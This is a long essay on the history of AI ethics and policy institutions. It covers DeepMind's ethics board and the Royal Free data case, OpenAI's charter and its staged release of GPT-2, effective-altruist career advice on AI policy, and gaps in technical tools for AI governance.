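When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they asked for an ethics board to deal with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical program that could do most of what people do with their minds. According to 9to5Google's summary of *DeepMind and Google*, an article by the journalist Hal Hodson for *The Economist*'s magazine *1843*, the companies had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. Under the contract, Google could not take control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own, and the ethics board would have sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created.

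Few ethics committees have had as much power on paper as this board, but its power would begin only once DeepMind had built an AGI, and somebody would have to decide when that had happened. In 2017, Suleyman was quoted in *DeepMind's new AI ethics unit is the company's next big move* as saying that the board had some outside members, had been "reasonably successful" and was concerned with problems ten to thirty years away. Google and DeepMind would not say who sat on it, so nobody outside could check what it had done.

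### The Royal Free hospital records

DeepMind's first serious ethical trouble concerned patient data, not AGI. On 30 September 2015 the Royal Free, a National Health Service (NHS) trust that manages a London hospital, signed an agreement with Google's British company. According to Inside Privacy, the agreement let DeepMind process about 1.6 million partial patient records, including those of people treated there in the previous five years. DeepMind was testing Streams, an app that warns doctors when a patient may have acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function.

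On 3 July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the Royal Free hospital had broken the Data Protection Act, partly because it had not told patients enough about the use of their records to test DeepMind's software (statement carried in Wired-Gov's *Royal Free*, 2017). Patients would expect a hospital to send their blood samples to an outside laboratory, but someone who had visited with a broken wrist four years earlier would hardly expect this use of their records.

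The regulator ruled against the Royal Free hospital, not DeepMind. It made the hospital sign a promise to change its practices but did not fine it. In *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* (2017), the law firm A&O Shearman doubted that the failure could have met the legal test for a fine, which required a likelihood of substantial damage or distress. By December, DeepMind was working with four NHS trusts on its Streams app (DeepMind, 2017), so the ruling did little to stop the app from spreading.

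### DeepMind Ethics & Society

DeepMind announced a research unit called DeepMind Ethics & Society on 3 October 2017, three months after the ruling. SiliconANGLE linked the two events in its headline, *Following health data controversy, Google’s DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017). But according to IBTimes UK, DeepMind had been preparing the unit for more than 18 months, so the work began by spring 2016. The hospital dispute may have made the unit more urgent, but the ruling can't have prompted its creation.

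Its leaders were Verity Harding, who had run public policy for Google in Europe, and Sean Legassick, a technology consultant. They had eight staff and hoped to triple that within a year. Six outside fellows advised them, including Bostrom and Manyika, who had both been involved in discussions around the 2015 research priorities. The others were the economists Diane Coyle and Jeffrey Sachs, the diplomat Christiana Figueres, who had led the United Nations climate negotiations, and Edward Felten, a computer scientist who had advised the Obama White House on AI.

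The research themes included privacy, the economic effects of automation, the values of AI systems, managing AI's risks, and accountability. Several of these had been in the short-term part of the research-priorities document. In *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, the two leaders, Legassick and Harding (2017), also took up that document's phrase "meaningful human control", but applied it to every use of AI, not only to weapons.

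Harding and Legassick promised to conduct and fund research, and DeepMind said it would publish all of it. They did not claim a right to stop a product or see a contract before DeepMind signed it. Their new unit could only comment on existing technology, and the ethics board's veto applied to a technology that had not been built.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), by the political philosopher Iason Gabriel, was one of the more useful papers from DeepMind's ethics research. Gabriel argued that engineers can't build a system able to follow any values and choose the values later, because some training methods suit certain moral theories better than others. A system that learns to maximise a reward, for example, is a better fit for theories that judge actions by their results than for theories based on rights. He also thought that people should look for principles that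 those with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, instead of trying to discover the one correct morality. MIRI's 2014 agenda had left most such questions to philosophers, but Gabriel's argument gives engineers a reason to ask them earlier.

### OpenAI's policy staff and charter

OpenAI formed its policy team without a dispute like the Royal Free's to prompt it. Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, told The Next Web (2018) that OpenAI had built its capabilities, safety and policy teams from scratch because there were good models for a technical laboratory but hardly any for an organisation that wanted the long-term effects of AI to go well.

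OpenAI's policy work began as part of Jack Clark's job. Clark, a former technology journalist, joined in 2016 and was strategy and communications director when he testified to a US House subcommittee in April 2018. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018), he asked for regular discussions between AI researchers and officials about norms, which could later become "templates for law". He wanted one agency, perhaps NIST, to take the lead in measuring AI for the government. He also suggested reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which had written more than 700 reports for Congress before it closed in 1995.

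An AI company has an interest in norms it helps write, and Clark said openly that such norms could make "reactive regulation" unnecessary. His advice on measurement is harder to explain by self-interest. He told the subcommittee that the government would get the most accurate view of AI by learning about it directly, which would have made officials less dependent on witnesses like him.

OpenAI had published its charter nine days earlier, promising to work with other research and policy institutions. It still published most of its AI research, but it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns, and to share more "safety, policy, and standards research". It also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even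 chance of the project succeeding within two years.

The charter gave policy research a purpose without giving the policy team any authority. OpenAI would judge whether a rival was safety-conscious and close to success, and would settle the details case by case. OpenAI also justified building the most capable systems on policy grounds, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient" to influence what AGI did to society. This argument has merit, since governments do listen more to people who know the newest systems. But in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, adding another strong competitor can make a race more dangerous, and the charter did not explain why OpenAI's influence would outweigh that danger.

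Brundage moved from FHI to OpenAI in 2018, and OpenAI's policy team also hired Amanda Askell, a philosopher, and Irene Solaiman. By March 2019, OpenAI had about 100 employees working on capabilities, safety and policy (OpenAI 2019). That month it announced a company, controlled by a non-profit board, whose first investors could earn up to 100 times their money. The policy staff now worked in a business with investors, although OpenAI said its mission would come first.

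### Social scientists for AI safety

In February 2019 Askell and Geoffrey Irving, who worked on safety at OpenAI, published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They started from the idea that engineers might teach AI systems human values by asking people questions. But people answer inconsistently, have biases and know too little about many subjects, so a method that works in theory may fail with real people.

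In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person who couldn't have answered it alone decides who won. This helps only if people find an honest argument more convincing than a clever dishonest one. Language models in 2019 could not debate well enough to test this, so Irving and Askell proposed using people instead. Two experts would argue, one of them for a false answer, in front of a judge who didn't know the subject. The method would look promising if judges chose the honest expert in 90 rounds out of 100. A result of 55 would be little better than chance, and psychologists could then investigate whether training the judges helped.

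Irving and Askell widened the range of people who could work on safety, and OpenAI planned to hire social scientists for experiments on human judgement. But Irving and Askell mainly wanted researchers who could do this work, not lawyers or political scientists. They asked how to make a system do what people want and left aside which people should decide.

### The staged release of GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, five days before Irving and Askell's article came out, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several coherent paragraphs from a short prompt. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The company published the results in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) but withheld the full model, the training code and the data because it feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It called this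 an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

Policy staff were heavily involved in this decision. Clark and Brundage were two of the post's seven authors, and Calo and Dafoe commented on drafts. Dario Amodei, whose "Concrete Problems" had covered only accidents, was also an author. Clark, Brundage and Amodei had all helped write the report on malicious uses of AI, which had suggested a year earlier that researchers might sometimes withhold their work. OpenAI also quoted its charter's prediction that it would publish less.

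At first OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it adopted a plan called staged release, publishing larger and larger versions and studying the effects of each before releasing the next. The size of a version is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Larger versions generally produced more convincing text. The table combines OpenAI's figures with the exact dates of the last two releases, which come from LLM Reference's *New AI Models* (2019) and ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019).

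| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| Early May | 355 million | 23% | Samples of text from all four versions, for people building detectors |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% | A report on the release and a model contract for sharing unreleased versions |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A detector for GPT-2's text and an updated report |

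OpenAI had originally given the two smaller sizes as 117 and 345 million, OpenAI later explained, because it had miscounted.

#### What OpenAI learned between releases

Researchers at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin worked with OpenAI on the larger versions of GPT-2 before their public release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported the results. Its first four authors all worked on policy.

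At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested how believable people found text generated by GPT-2. By November they had average credibility scores out of 10 for three versions: 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model released in May, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model released in August, and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI was more willing to release the full model because it scored only 0.19 points higher than the August version. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the May version, but most of that increase had come with the August release. If a company compares each release only with the previous one, small increases can add up to a large one.

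Researchers at Middlebury further trained GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts and found that it could then write propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. If a website receives a million articles, 10,000 of them written by a model, a detector that is right about 95% of both kinds will catch 9,500 machine-written articles but also flag 49,500 human-written ones, so only about one flag in six will be correct. At 99.9%, the accuracy OpenAI thought a usable detector would probably need, about nine in ten flags would be correct.

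OpenAI's staff also watched public forums for signs of misuse. They saw people discussing it but found no sign that anyone was writing the necessary code. This is fair evidence about amateurs but weak evidence about governments, which don't plan propaganda on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this. They thought media attention to the February announcement had prompted most of the discussion, which had declined by May.

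#### The critics

That finding supports one of the main complaints about OpenAI's announcement. According to The Next Web, OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance under an embargo, and their stories appeared together under headlines about a program too dangerous to release. Anima Anandkumar, a machine learning researcher, accused OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait. Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist, also criticised the announcement, though he thought OpenAI's worries might be sincere. He considered GPT-2 ordinary research that dozens of other laboratories could soon match, so he didn't see what withholding it achieved.

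The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objected that journalists could try the full model while academics could not. OpenAI had published a list of possible harms, but no serious assessment of how likely they were. It had also called its decision "responsible disclosure", after the practice in computer security. The EFF doubted the comparison, as Shevlane and Dafoe later did, because fake news has no quick fix. It also objected that OpenAI had set no date for publishing the model. It wanted OpenAI to give academics access and consult people outside the company before making such decisions.

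Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, argued in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* that secrecy suits technologies that destroy things, such as nuclear weapons, but not those that deceive people. Stalin could remove his enemies from photographs because few people knew photographs could be altered. Photoshop did much less harm because everybody knew about it. This is a good argument against permanent secrecy but a weaker one against a delay, since people need time to become sceptical. Zhang accepted that a short delay with a fixed end date might sometimes be sensible.

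By August several groups had trained similar models. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, decided not to publish his after discussing it with others. Vanya Cohen and Aaron Gokaslan of Brown University published theirs, partly to show how easily others could do it. Cohen told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding such models mostly slowed down research on countermeasures, because the models were the best tools for detecting their own text.

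Clark replied in the same article that the AI community would one day need examples of how to handle far more dangerous research, and that OpenAI had to create them because none existed. This reply doesn't depend on GPT-2 being dangerous, and OpenAI would have been in a stronger position if it had opened with this argument in February. Researchers would have had little reason for alarm at a rehearsal, but the announcement made it look like an emergency.

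OpenAI acted on some of the criticism. It gave outside researchers access and replaced its open-ended refusal with a series of releases, although the last one came more than two months after Cohen and Gokaslan's model. It had also persuaded others to try staged release, including the Allen Institute for AI, which used it for its language model Grover. The institute's head, Oren Etzioni, praised the intention but wondered "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

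So the technical decision that policy staff shaped was when to release the model. They had less influence over what other companies did later. Solaiman pointed out in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that Stability AI had planned a staged release for its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. The model leaked 12 days after the first stage.

### The Partnership on AI and Google's council

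Companies also set up bodies that were supposed to bring in outsiders. Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016, and OpenAI and many non-profits joined later. The Partnership was meant to develop good practices, but its members did not have to follow them. In March 2019 it held a discussion of publication norms with OpenAI, and in June the two began a project on the subject. Salesforce tested an early version of the resulting process before publishing its language model. Access Now, a digital rights group, left the Partnership in October 2020, saying that it had not seen the Partnership change the companies' attitudes.

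On 26 March 2019 Google named eight outsiders to its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which would advise it on difficult subjects such as facial recognition. They included Bryson, who had opposed legal personhood for robots, Floridi, who had argued about the right to explanation, and Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against James's appointment, citing her statements about transgender people and immigrants, and one member resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met.

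The council could only have advised Google on questions the company chose to bring to it. The employees who signed the petition had no formal power over the council, but Google needed them to stay, and in nine days they influenced the company more than the council probably would have in a year.

### What happened to the teams

DeepMind lost most of its special protections. Its panel of unpaid outside reviewers for health work, appointed in 2016, ended when Google announced in late 2018 that it would take over the team behind Streams. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarised a *Wall Street Journal* report that Google had ended talks with DeepMind's managers, who wanted more independence and had considered a legal structure like a non-profit's. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. Manyika, once an outside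 fellow, became a Google executive in 2022. Hassabis stepped aside as DeepMind's chief executive in August 2026, and his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Google's chief executive (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, Axios, 2026).

OpenAI kept the idea of releasing AI in stages after the people who had developed it left. Its next model, GPT-3, came out in 2020 as a paid service, and OpenAI never published the model itself. This let the company watch for misuse, as the GPT-2 team would have wanted, and also charge customers. Because both motives favoured the same decision, it is hard to tell them apart. They were easier to distinguish in October 2022, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, emailed the board about publishing a model roughly as capable as GPT-3. He wrote that this would help to discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder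 for new efforts to get funded". His argument was about competition, not the balance of benefit and misuse that Solaiman and colleagues had tried to measure. The email became public in a 2026 lawsuit, and Willison (2026) reprinted it.

In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles, which index.vn compared with the 2018 charter. The term AGI appears twice in the new principles, down from twelve times in the charter. OpenAI describes its approach as "iterative deployment", so that society can adjust to each new level of AI. In 2019 the GPT-2 team used much the same argument to justify delay, releasing one version at a time, but OpenAI now also uses it as a reason to keep releasing products.

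All four policy researchers who led the GPT-2 report have left OpenAI. Clark co-founded Anthropic, Askell joined him there, and Solaiman went to the AI company Hugging Face. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people (Fortune, 2024). Brundage left that October, and OpenAI closed his AGI Readiness team. The team had advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the rest of the world were for AGI, and Brundage thought neither was ready.

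According to Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, he said he left partly because OpenAI had put growing limits on what he could publish, and partly because people often dismissed warnings about AI as hype when they came from a company. OpenAI had also narrowed his job over the years, from testing methods and current governance questions to AGI alone. Altman similarly criticised Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company.

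OpenAI kept hiring for policy. It appointed Chris Lehane, a political strategist, to run global affairs, and Ronnie Chatterji, a former chief economist at the US Department of Commerce, took over Brundage's economics researchers. The company was replacing people who studied difficult questions with people who represented it or advised it on business and government. Brundage had shown Altman drafts of his farewell post, and he still encouraged people who cared about safety to work at OpenAI.

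OpenAI offered him money, computing power and early access to its models for his new work. He had not decided whether to accept. Accepting might make him less independent, or make him seem less independent, but refusing would leave him judging systems that he could not examine properly. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had suggested a way around this problem. A neutral "staged release board" would choose who gets early access to a model, so that auditors need not fear losing access if they publish unflattering results.

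## Advice to effective altruists on AI policy careers, 2017 to 2019

In 2017, the year before he joined OpenAI, Brundage wrote a guide to careers in AI policy for 80,000 Hours. The charity, which grew out of effective altruism, considered shaping AI's development one of the best uses of a career because the problem was large and neglected. But until about 2019, the movement usually advised people who cared about AI policy to learn, find influential jobs and hold off on pushing for particular laws.

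### The 80,000 Hours guide

Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* covers decisions that companies and professions, as well as governments, make about AI. Brundage separated short-term issues, such as liability for driverless cars, from long-term ones, which would become serious only when AI was much more advanced. He estimated that less than 10% of AI policy work dealt with the long-term issues, and he expected new contributions there to do more good.

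Many of Brundage's questions are like those in FLI's survey. He asked when a government should regulate autonomous weapons cheap enough for private citizens to own, and whether it should subsidise computing power for institutions that have to defend themselves against hackers. The hardest questions were about systems with very broad abilities. If such a system were told to make money, it might break the law in a way that nobody had noticed during testing. He therefore asked whether developers could agree beforehand on what counts as a risky deployment, and which of their agreements would be enforceable.

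He described four kinds of work: research, jobs inside governments and companies, advocacy, and recruiting. He thought research was more valuable than advocacy for the time being, because there were few good proposals to advocate. He expected people inside governments to matter a great deal eventually, but probably not for years, and nobody knew which agencies would matter most by then. He advised them to gain experience, make contacts and work towards more influential posts.

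People who wanted to do research on the long-term issues had few places to go, although 80,000 Hours called an interview about the guide *The world desperately needs AI strategists*. Brundage's "nearly comprehensive" list has eight entries, including the centres at Oxford and Cambridge, DeepMind and OpenAI. In an appendix, 80,000 Hours asked Nick Beckstead, who funded AI research at Open Philanthropy, to name three people who might supervise a doctorate in AI policy. Beckstead named only Dafoe, and added that a student could also go to Oxford without a supervisor who knew the subject and try to work with FHI. He suggested that self-directed people spend 50 to 500 hours on one question to find out whether they could make progress.

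### Flynn's argument for waiting

Carrick Flynn saw this mismatch from the other side, because he recruited staff for FHI and managed its AI strategy programme. He had arrived about two years earlier on a three-week contract as a temporary office manager. On 27 September 2017, Flynn (2017), in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, explained to effective altruists why most of them could not contribute directly yet. His argument has five premises:

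1. Nobody can tell which policies on advanced AI are good until somebody answers some very large strategic questions.
2. These questions are too tangled and badly defined for ordinary specialists, so somebody has to do "disentanglement research" on them first.
3. Very few people are good at disentanglement research, and it is hard to know in advance who they are.
4. FHI and similar organisations have too few managers and administrators to absorb many newcomers.
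5. Governments find it hard to reverse a bad policy once they have adopted it.

Flynn concluded that the few people who could do disentanglement research should start at once, wherever they were working. FHI and its peers also needed administrators and some specialists in areas such as Chinese politics, international law and forecasting. Everyone else, however talented, should build up their skills, get into positions of influence and stay in touch until the direction was clearer.

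He didn't want them to lose interest. He thought many people might one day have to act quickly within a short period, and he wanted them in place before it began. He especially recommended influential jobs in the US federal government, even to people with a small chance of getting one.

The first premise is the most important because, without it, the next three show that strategy research was short of people but give no reason for anyone else to stop working on policy. Flynn supported this premise with a list of questions that he thought nobody could answer yet, including whether governments should set up national AI laboratories, tighten intellectual property law for machine learning or impose strict liability for AI accidents. He had heard thoughtful people argue, tentatively, that openness and antitrust law might be harmful and that invasive surveillance might be good. These arguments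 surprised him, and he took them as a sign that ordinary political instincts could be unreliable here.

Flynn was confident of only three recommendations to governments: fund safety research, commit to using AI for the common good, and avoid arms races. He tentatively added a fourth, international research projects in neutral countries. Brundage, who read a draft, doubted the fourth because a big new project might leak information and make the subject more political. He suggested that governments could instead subsidise existing developers who agreed to inspections.

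### What disentanglement research is

Flynn used "disentanglement research", which he called a "squishy made-up term", to mean research in an area where people haven't yet settled the main concepts, questions or methods. His example of somebody who did it well was Bostrom. *Disentanglement research*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, still uses his definition.

He believed it was a separate aptitude, like an ear for languages, and that only a record of success could show who had it. He had tried it himself and failed. His best instructions were to read about a topic and then "do magic", so he asked two colleagues at FHI for something more useful. Jade Leung suggested, for instance, a model of one part of the subject that names its components and the links between them. Ben Garfinkel gave an example of a question that needed disentangling: what are the plausible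 ways AI could develop, and how do their implications for policy differ? He wanted a list of scenarios good enough that somebody could say a policy would help in two of them but not in a third.

One of the subjects Flynn listed was how to prevent or calm an arms race. A student who starts from that question soon gets stuck, because the answer depends on whether companies or governments build the most capable systems, how fast the systems improve, and how much each side can see of the other's work. A disentangler would separate these unknowns and fix some of them, for example by assuming that private companies in a few countries are in the lead and that their systems improve steadily over ten years.

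A political scientist could then study how often governments have sped up a weapons programme because they overestimated a rival. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, though it was actually behind. Historians can trace in the archives what officials knew and when. A lawyer could study whether a government may admit foreign inspectors to a private laboratory. A US law lets international inspectors into private chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, with rules about consent and warrants. The lawyer could work out which of those rules would suit a company whose secrets are in its software.

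If AI instead improved enormously within a few weeks, the history of the missile gap would still be useful, because it is about how governments behave when they are guessing. But a laboratory could pass its annual inspection in January and have a different system by March, so the lawyer would do better to study who could legally order a company to stop work the same day. Garfinkel wanted the list because the choice of scenario determines which legal question is worth a year of someone's work.

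The example also counts against Flynn. The political scientist's question is worth studying in both scenarios, and she could have thought of it without Bostrom's help. Some readers of Flynn's draft had the same doubt. They accepted that disentanglement research existed but disagreed with him about how many well-defined questions were already available and how useful the answers would be.

### The fear of acting too early

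Flynn expected early mistakes to be hard to reverse. A campaigner who has just persuaded a legislature to pass a law will have trouble persuading it to pass the opposite one, and it is much easier to start an arms race than to stop one. Brundage warned that well-meant work could do harm. Telling officials that AI would give their country a strategic advantage, without saying enough about cooperation, could make a race more likely, and sensational or careless analysis could discredit the subject.

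Such mistakes become more likely as more people can make them, even if each person is careful. Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas named this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one member of a group can do something that affects everyone. If the members judge the action separately, the one with the most optimistic estimate goes ahead, and that estimate is probably too high.

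Suppose several organisations are each considering whether to warn a defence ministry publicly that AI will decide the next war. The warning would do harm, but each organisation has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it would help. The chance that the ministry hears the warning is 10% with one organisation and about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰) with ten, because only one of them has to get it wrong.

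A group can protect itself by acting only when everyone agrees, but then a single mistake can block a proposal that would do good. The table shows both effects, assuming each organisation misjudges a proposal 10% of the time.

| Organisations | Harmful proposal: chance that at least one goes ahead | Good proposal: chance that all of them approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 3 | 27% | 73% |
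| 10 | 65% | 35% |
| 20 | 88% | 12% |

A majority vote does much better. If six of the ten organisations had to approve, the harmful warning would go out about one time in 7,000. These figures assume that the organisations make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely in a small movement whose members read the same forum. If all ten shared the same wrong idea, voting would not prevent the mistake.

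The unilateralist's curse is a good reason to be careful with publicity, because one person can give an interview or alarm a general. It is a weaker reason to stay out of legislation, because nobody can pass a law alone, and opponents, officials and courts can all object. Someone who answered a civil servant's questions about AI in 2017 was adding one opinion to many others. Flynn's rule against proposing concrete policy too soon did not distinguish between publicity and legislation.

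### The objections in the comments

The best objection came from a commenter who claimed an inside view of Washington. The commenter said that policymakers had paid little attention when AlphaGo won at Go, but had noticed Putin's remark that month that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Think tanks were hiring, and China had published its national strategy. The commenter argued that if people who worried about advanced AI held back, governments would still make policy, and it would be worse. Whoever arrived first would also gain influence over later decisions and over how officials saw the subject, for example as a matter of safety or of military advantage. The commenter thought reversible early mistakes could even be useful, because the same mistakes would do more harm later.

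This reverses Flynn's fifth premise. If early policies are hard to undo, it matters more who is there when governments write them. Flynn's argument would work if effective altruists could keep the question open by waiting, but their waiting would not stop the governments of the United States and China from making policy.

Others doubted that theory had to come before practice. One commenter thought that nobody could foresee all the pitfalls of a policy, and that trying things and learning from the results might be a better plan. Another, who had experience of the medical establishment, wrote that if ten clever effective altruists drew up hypotheses about it, they would produce nonsense that someone with years in the field could refute in minutes. Governments and AI companies are complicated too, so people might learn more by working inside them on less important matters. A third commenter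 asked why effective altruists should work out AI strategy themselves when they could consult experts in other fields who already had the knowledge.

Several readers complained that Flynn had made it hard for them to help. One wrote that the post had both made them aware of the problem and dissuaded them from working on it, and proposed that Bostrom design a short test so that people could find out whether they had the skill. Another had searched the MIRI and FHI websites for the word "disentanglement" and found nothing, and wanted three examples of good disentanglement research and a list of open questions. Lee Sharkey remarked that the idea seemed to need disentangling, and asked for examples from outside AI.

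The replies were fairly thin. When one reader asked which existing disciplines came closest to disentanglement research, the answer was very good analytic philosophy, Thomas Schelling's work on nuclear strategy and Ronald Coase's work in economics. Schelling and Coase are helpful examples, but few students could use them as a practical standard. 80,000 Hours offered career coaching. The EA Forum's list of posts on the topic shows that someone was still asking how to define disentanglement research in June 2019.

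### "No longer endorsed"

The EA Forum's copy of Flynn's post now has the words "No longer endorsed" at the top, but the LessWrong copy does not. The note has no date, signature or explanation. Authors can edit their own posts on the forum, so Flynn most likely added it himself. A reader who asked him in 2020 for an update on disentanglement and jobs didn't mention the note, which is slight evidence that it was added later.

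Flynn offered no explanation, so it is unclear which premise he gave up. He might have decided that the bottleneck had cleared, that it had never been so narrow, or that his job advice was out of date. In 2022 he ran for Congress in Oregon and lost the Democratic primary. In 2017 he had recommended such attempts at positions of influence, despite their low probability of success.

### Encouragement from 2019

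In January 2019, 80,000 Hours published *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy* by Niel Bowerman, who had commented on a draft of Brundage's guide. Bowerman argued that the US government would probably be a key actor in the development of advanced AI, and that it could cause or help prevent a race in which developers neglected safety. He thought there was room for hundreds of people to build expertise, but warned that the path was high-risk and that many might achieve little. 80,000 Hours later added a notice to Brundage's guide telling American citizens to start with its advice on US policy instead.

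Like Flynn, Bowerman advised most people to prepare as their next step. He presented government work as possibly one of the best careers open to a thoughtful American, whereas Flynn had told a large majority of his readers that they would find it hard to contribute in the near term.

Nobody answered Flynn's questions about liability or national laboratories in the sixteen months between the two articles, but more jobs became available and governments grew more interested. CSET opened in the same month as Bowerman's article, and its early work on visas did not need answers to those questions. Forum members published a guide to AI governance careers for Europeans in May 2020 and advice on running a reading group a month later.

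### Whether the bottleneck was real

Flynn was right that the organisations were short of capacity. FHI alone had four administrative jobs to fill that autumn, and Beckstead could think of only one obvious supervisor. GovAI's first summer fellowship, in 2019, drew many applicants, so Flynn's post had probably not put many people off.

It is more doubtful that the bottleneck in ideas eased. Flynn expected that disentanglement would produce questions that specialists could study, that their answers would show which policies were good, and that policy work would then open up. Years later, people in the field were still waiting for the first step. In July 2021, Muehlhauser wrote in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* that Open Philanthropy could not spend money on AI governance as fast as it wanted to, partly because it could not tell which goals were worth pursuing, or even which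 would do more good than harm. The *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2023) started from the premise that the field still lacked "strategic clarity". It asked 229 people who knew the subject about 53 possible goals, and 107 replied.

By then people had been working on AI policy for years. CSET had advised Congress, and the EU had drafted its AI Act. Some of this work probably did not need strategic clarity, and some probably went ahead without the clarity it needed. A visa rule for researchers needs little strategic clarity, but a decision to start a national AI laboratory needs much more.

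Leung noticed a gap in Flynn's scheme before he published it. It had one category for strategy research and another for carrying out policies, and she asked where research comparing possible policies belonged. Scherer and Tutt had done such research, and Scherer had compared strict liability with negligence in detail the year before Flynn listed strict liability among the questions that had to wait. Flynn could reply that their answers might be wrong for far more advanced systems, but a lawyer can test that only by starting from proposals like theirs.

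Muehlhauser's other reason for the slow spending was a shortage of people. Very few shared Open Philanthropy's longtermism, the view that the effects of present actions on the distant future matter enormously, and fewer still had the skills and experience for AI governance. He was writing nearly four years after Flynn had advised effective altruists to build up those skills. Four years is not long in a government career, since a student who read the post in 2017 and then took a two-year master's degree would have had only about two years of work experience. But the shortage could also have arisen because the advice to wait kept some people from jobs where they could have learned. Muehlhauser's account isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

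Participants disagree in hindsight about this advice. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, wrote that those who had warned of "downside risks" and recommended sticking to current issues were wrong. He helps lead ControlAI, which campaigns for binding regulation of superintelligence. In little more than a year, it had briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 of them had backed its campaign. This shows that politicians will now listen to talk of extinction without dismissing the people who raise it. It is weaker evidence about 2017, when ChatGPT did not exist and few voters had used anything like it. Lawmakers' support for the campaign also doesn't show whether the resulting laws will be good.

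Another participant, who had been pessimistic about policy from about 2018 to 2021, later admitted having wrongly assumed that no development in AI would alarm governments enough to change the politics. But the participant still stood by the criticism that many effective altruists in those years had sought positions of power without a policy to pursue there, trusting that somebody else in the network would supply one. This fairly describes Flynn's plan, and he would probably have agreed, since he had said openly that the policies would come later. The plan depended on the few disentanglers finishing in time, and when governments began asking for advice on the most advanced systems in 2023, the people in influential posts had to work out much of that advice on the job.

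## Whether separate fields left policymakers short of technical expertise

The governments that wanted advice in 2023 had too few staff who understood the most advanced AI systems and too few ways to check companies' claims about those systems. One criticism is that the split between safety research and governance research caused both shortages.

An agency that licenses AI models has to measure what each model can do and check whether the company described its training honestly. Developing ways to do this doesn't make any model safer, so safety researchers had little reason to try, and most political scientists wouldn't know how. If both groups kept to their own questions, nobody would build the measurements and checks that a regulator needs.

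### The critique in print

*Foundations for the Future* (2021), an article on designing institutions for AI governance, makes a modest early version of this argument. A public body that can't verify claims about what is technically possible may lose much of its influence to someone who can. The US road safety agency was in that position when it had to ask NASA about Toyota's software.

The fullest version of this argument is in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024). Its 33 authors include Garfinkel of GovAI and Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's report on releasing GPT-2. They write that officials often know too little to tell where to intervene or which measure would work, and often lack the technical tools to carry out a policy they have already chosen. They define technical AI governance as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective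 governance of AI". This places it between safety research, which aims to make systems safer directly, and Dafoe's 2018 agenda, which they describe as mainly social and political.

Reuel and colleagues describe a gap but don't blame anyone for it, so the claim that the separation of the fields caused it needs separate evidence.

Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviewed the main policies that rely on controlling computing hardware and found that they assume such controls are technically feasible without demonstrating it. Raji and Dobbe made a related criticism of "Concrete Problems", but they wanted safety researchers to study organisations, while Reuel and colleagues want engineers to build things for regulators.

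### What was missing in 2024

Reuel and colleagues sort the missing tools by six abilities a government might want: assessing a system, getting access to it, verifying claims about it, keeping it secure, turning legal aims into technical requirements, and monitoring the industry as a whole. They apply the first four separately to training data, computing power, models and the public's use of models.

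Their examples show how basic some of the gaps were. They call the assessment of some systems "more an art than a science" and ask how to measure whether a set of tests is thorough. Outside auditors can usually only send prompts to a model and read its answers. This may give misleading results, but companies fear that allowing more access could lead to theft. Regulators have no robust way to check whether a company trained a model on a particular dataset, because the company can show inspectors one dataset and train on another.

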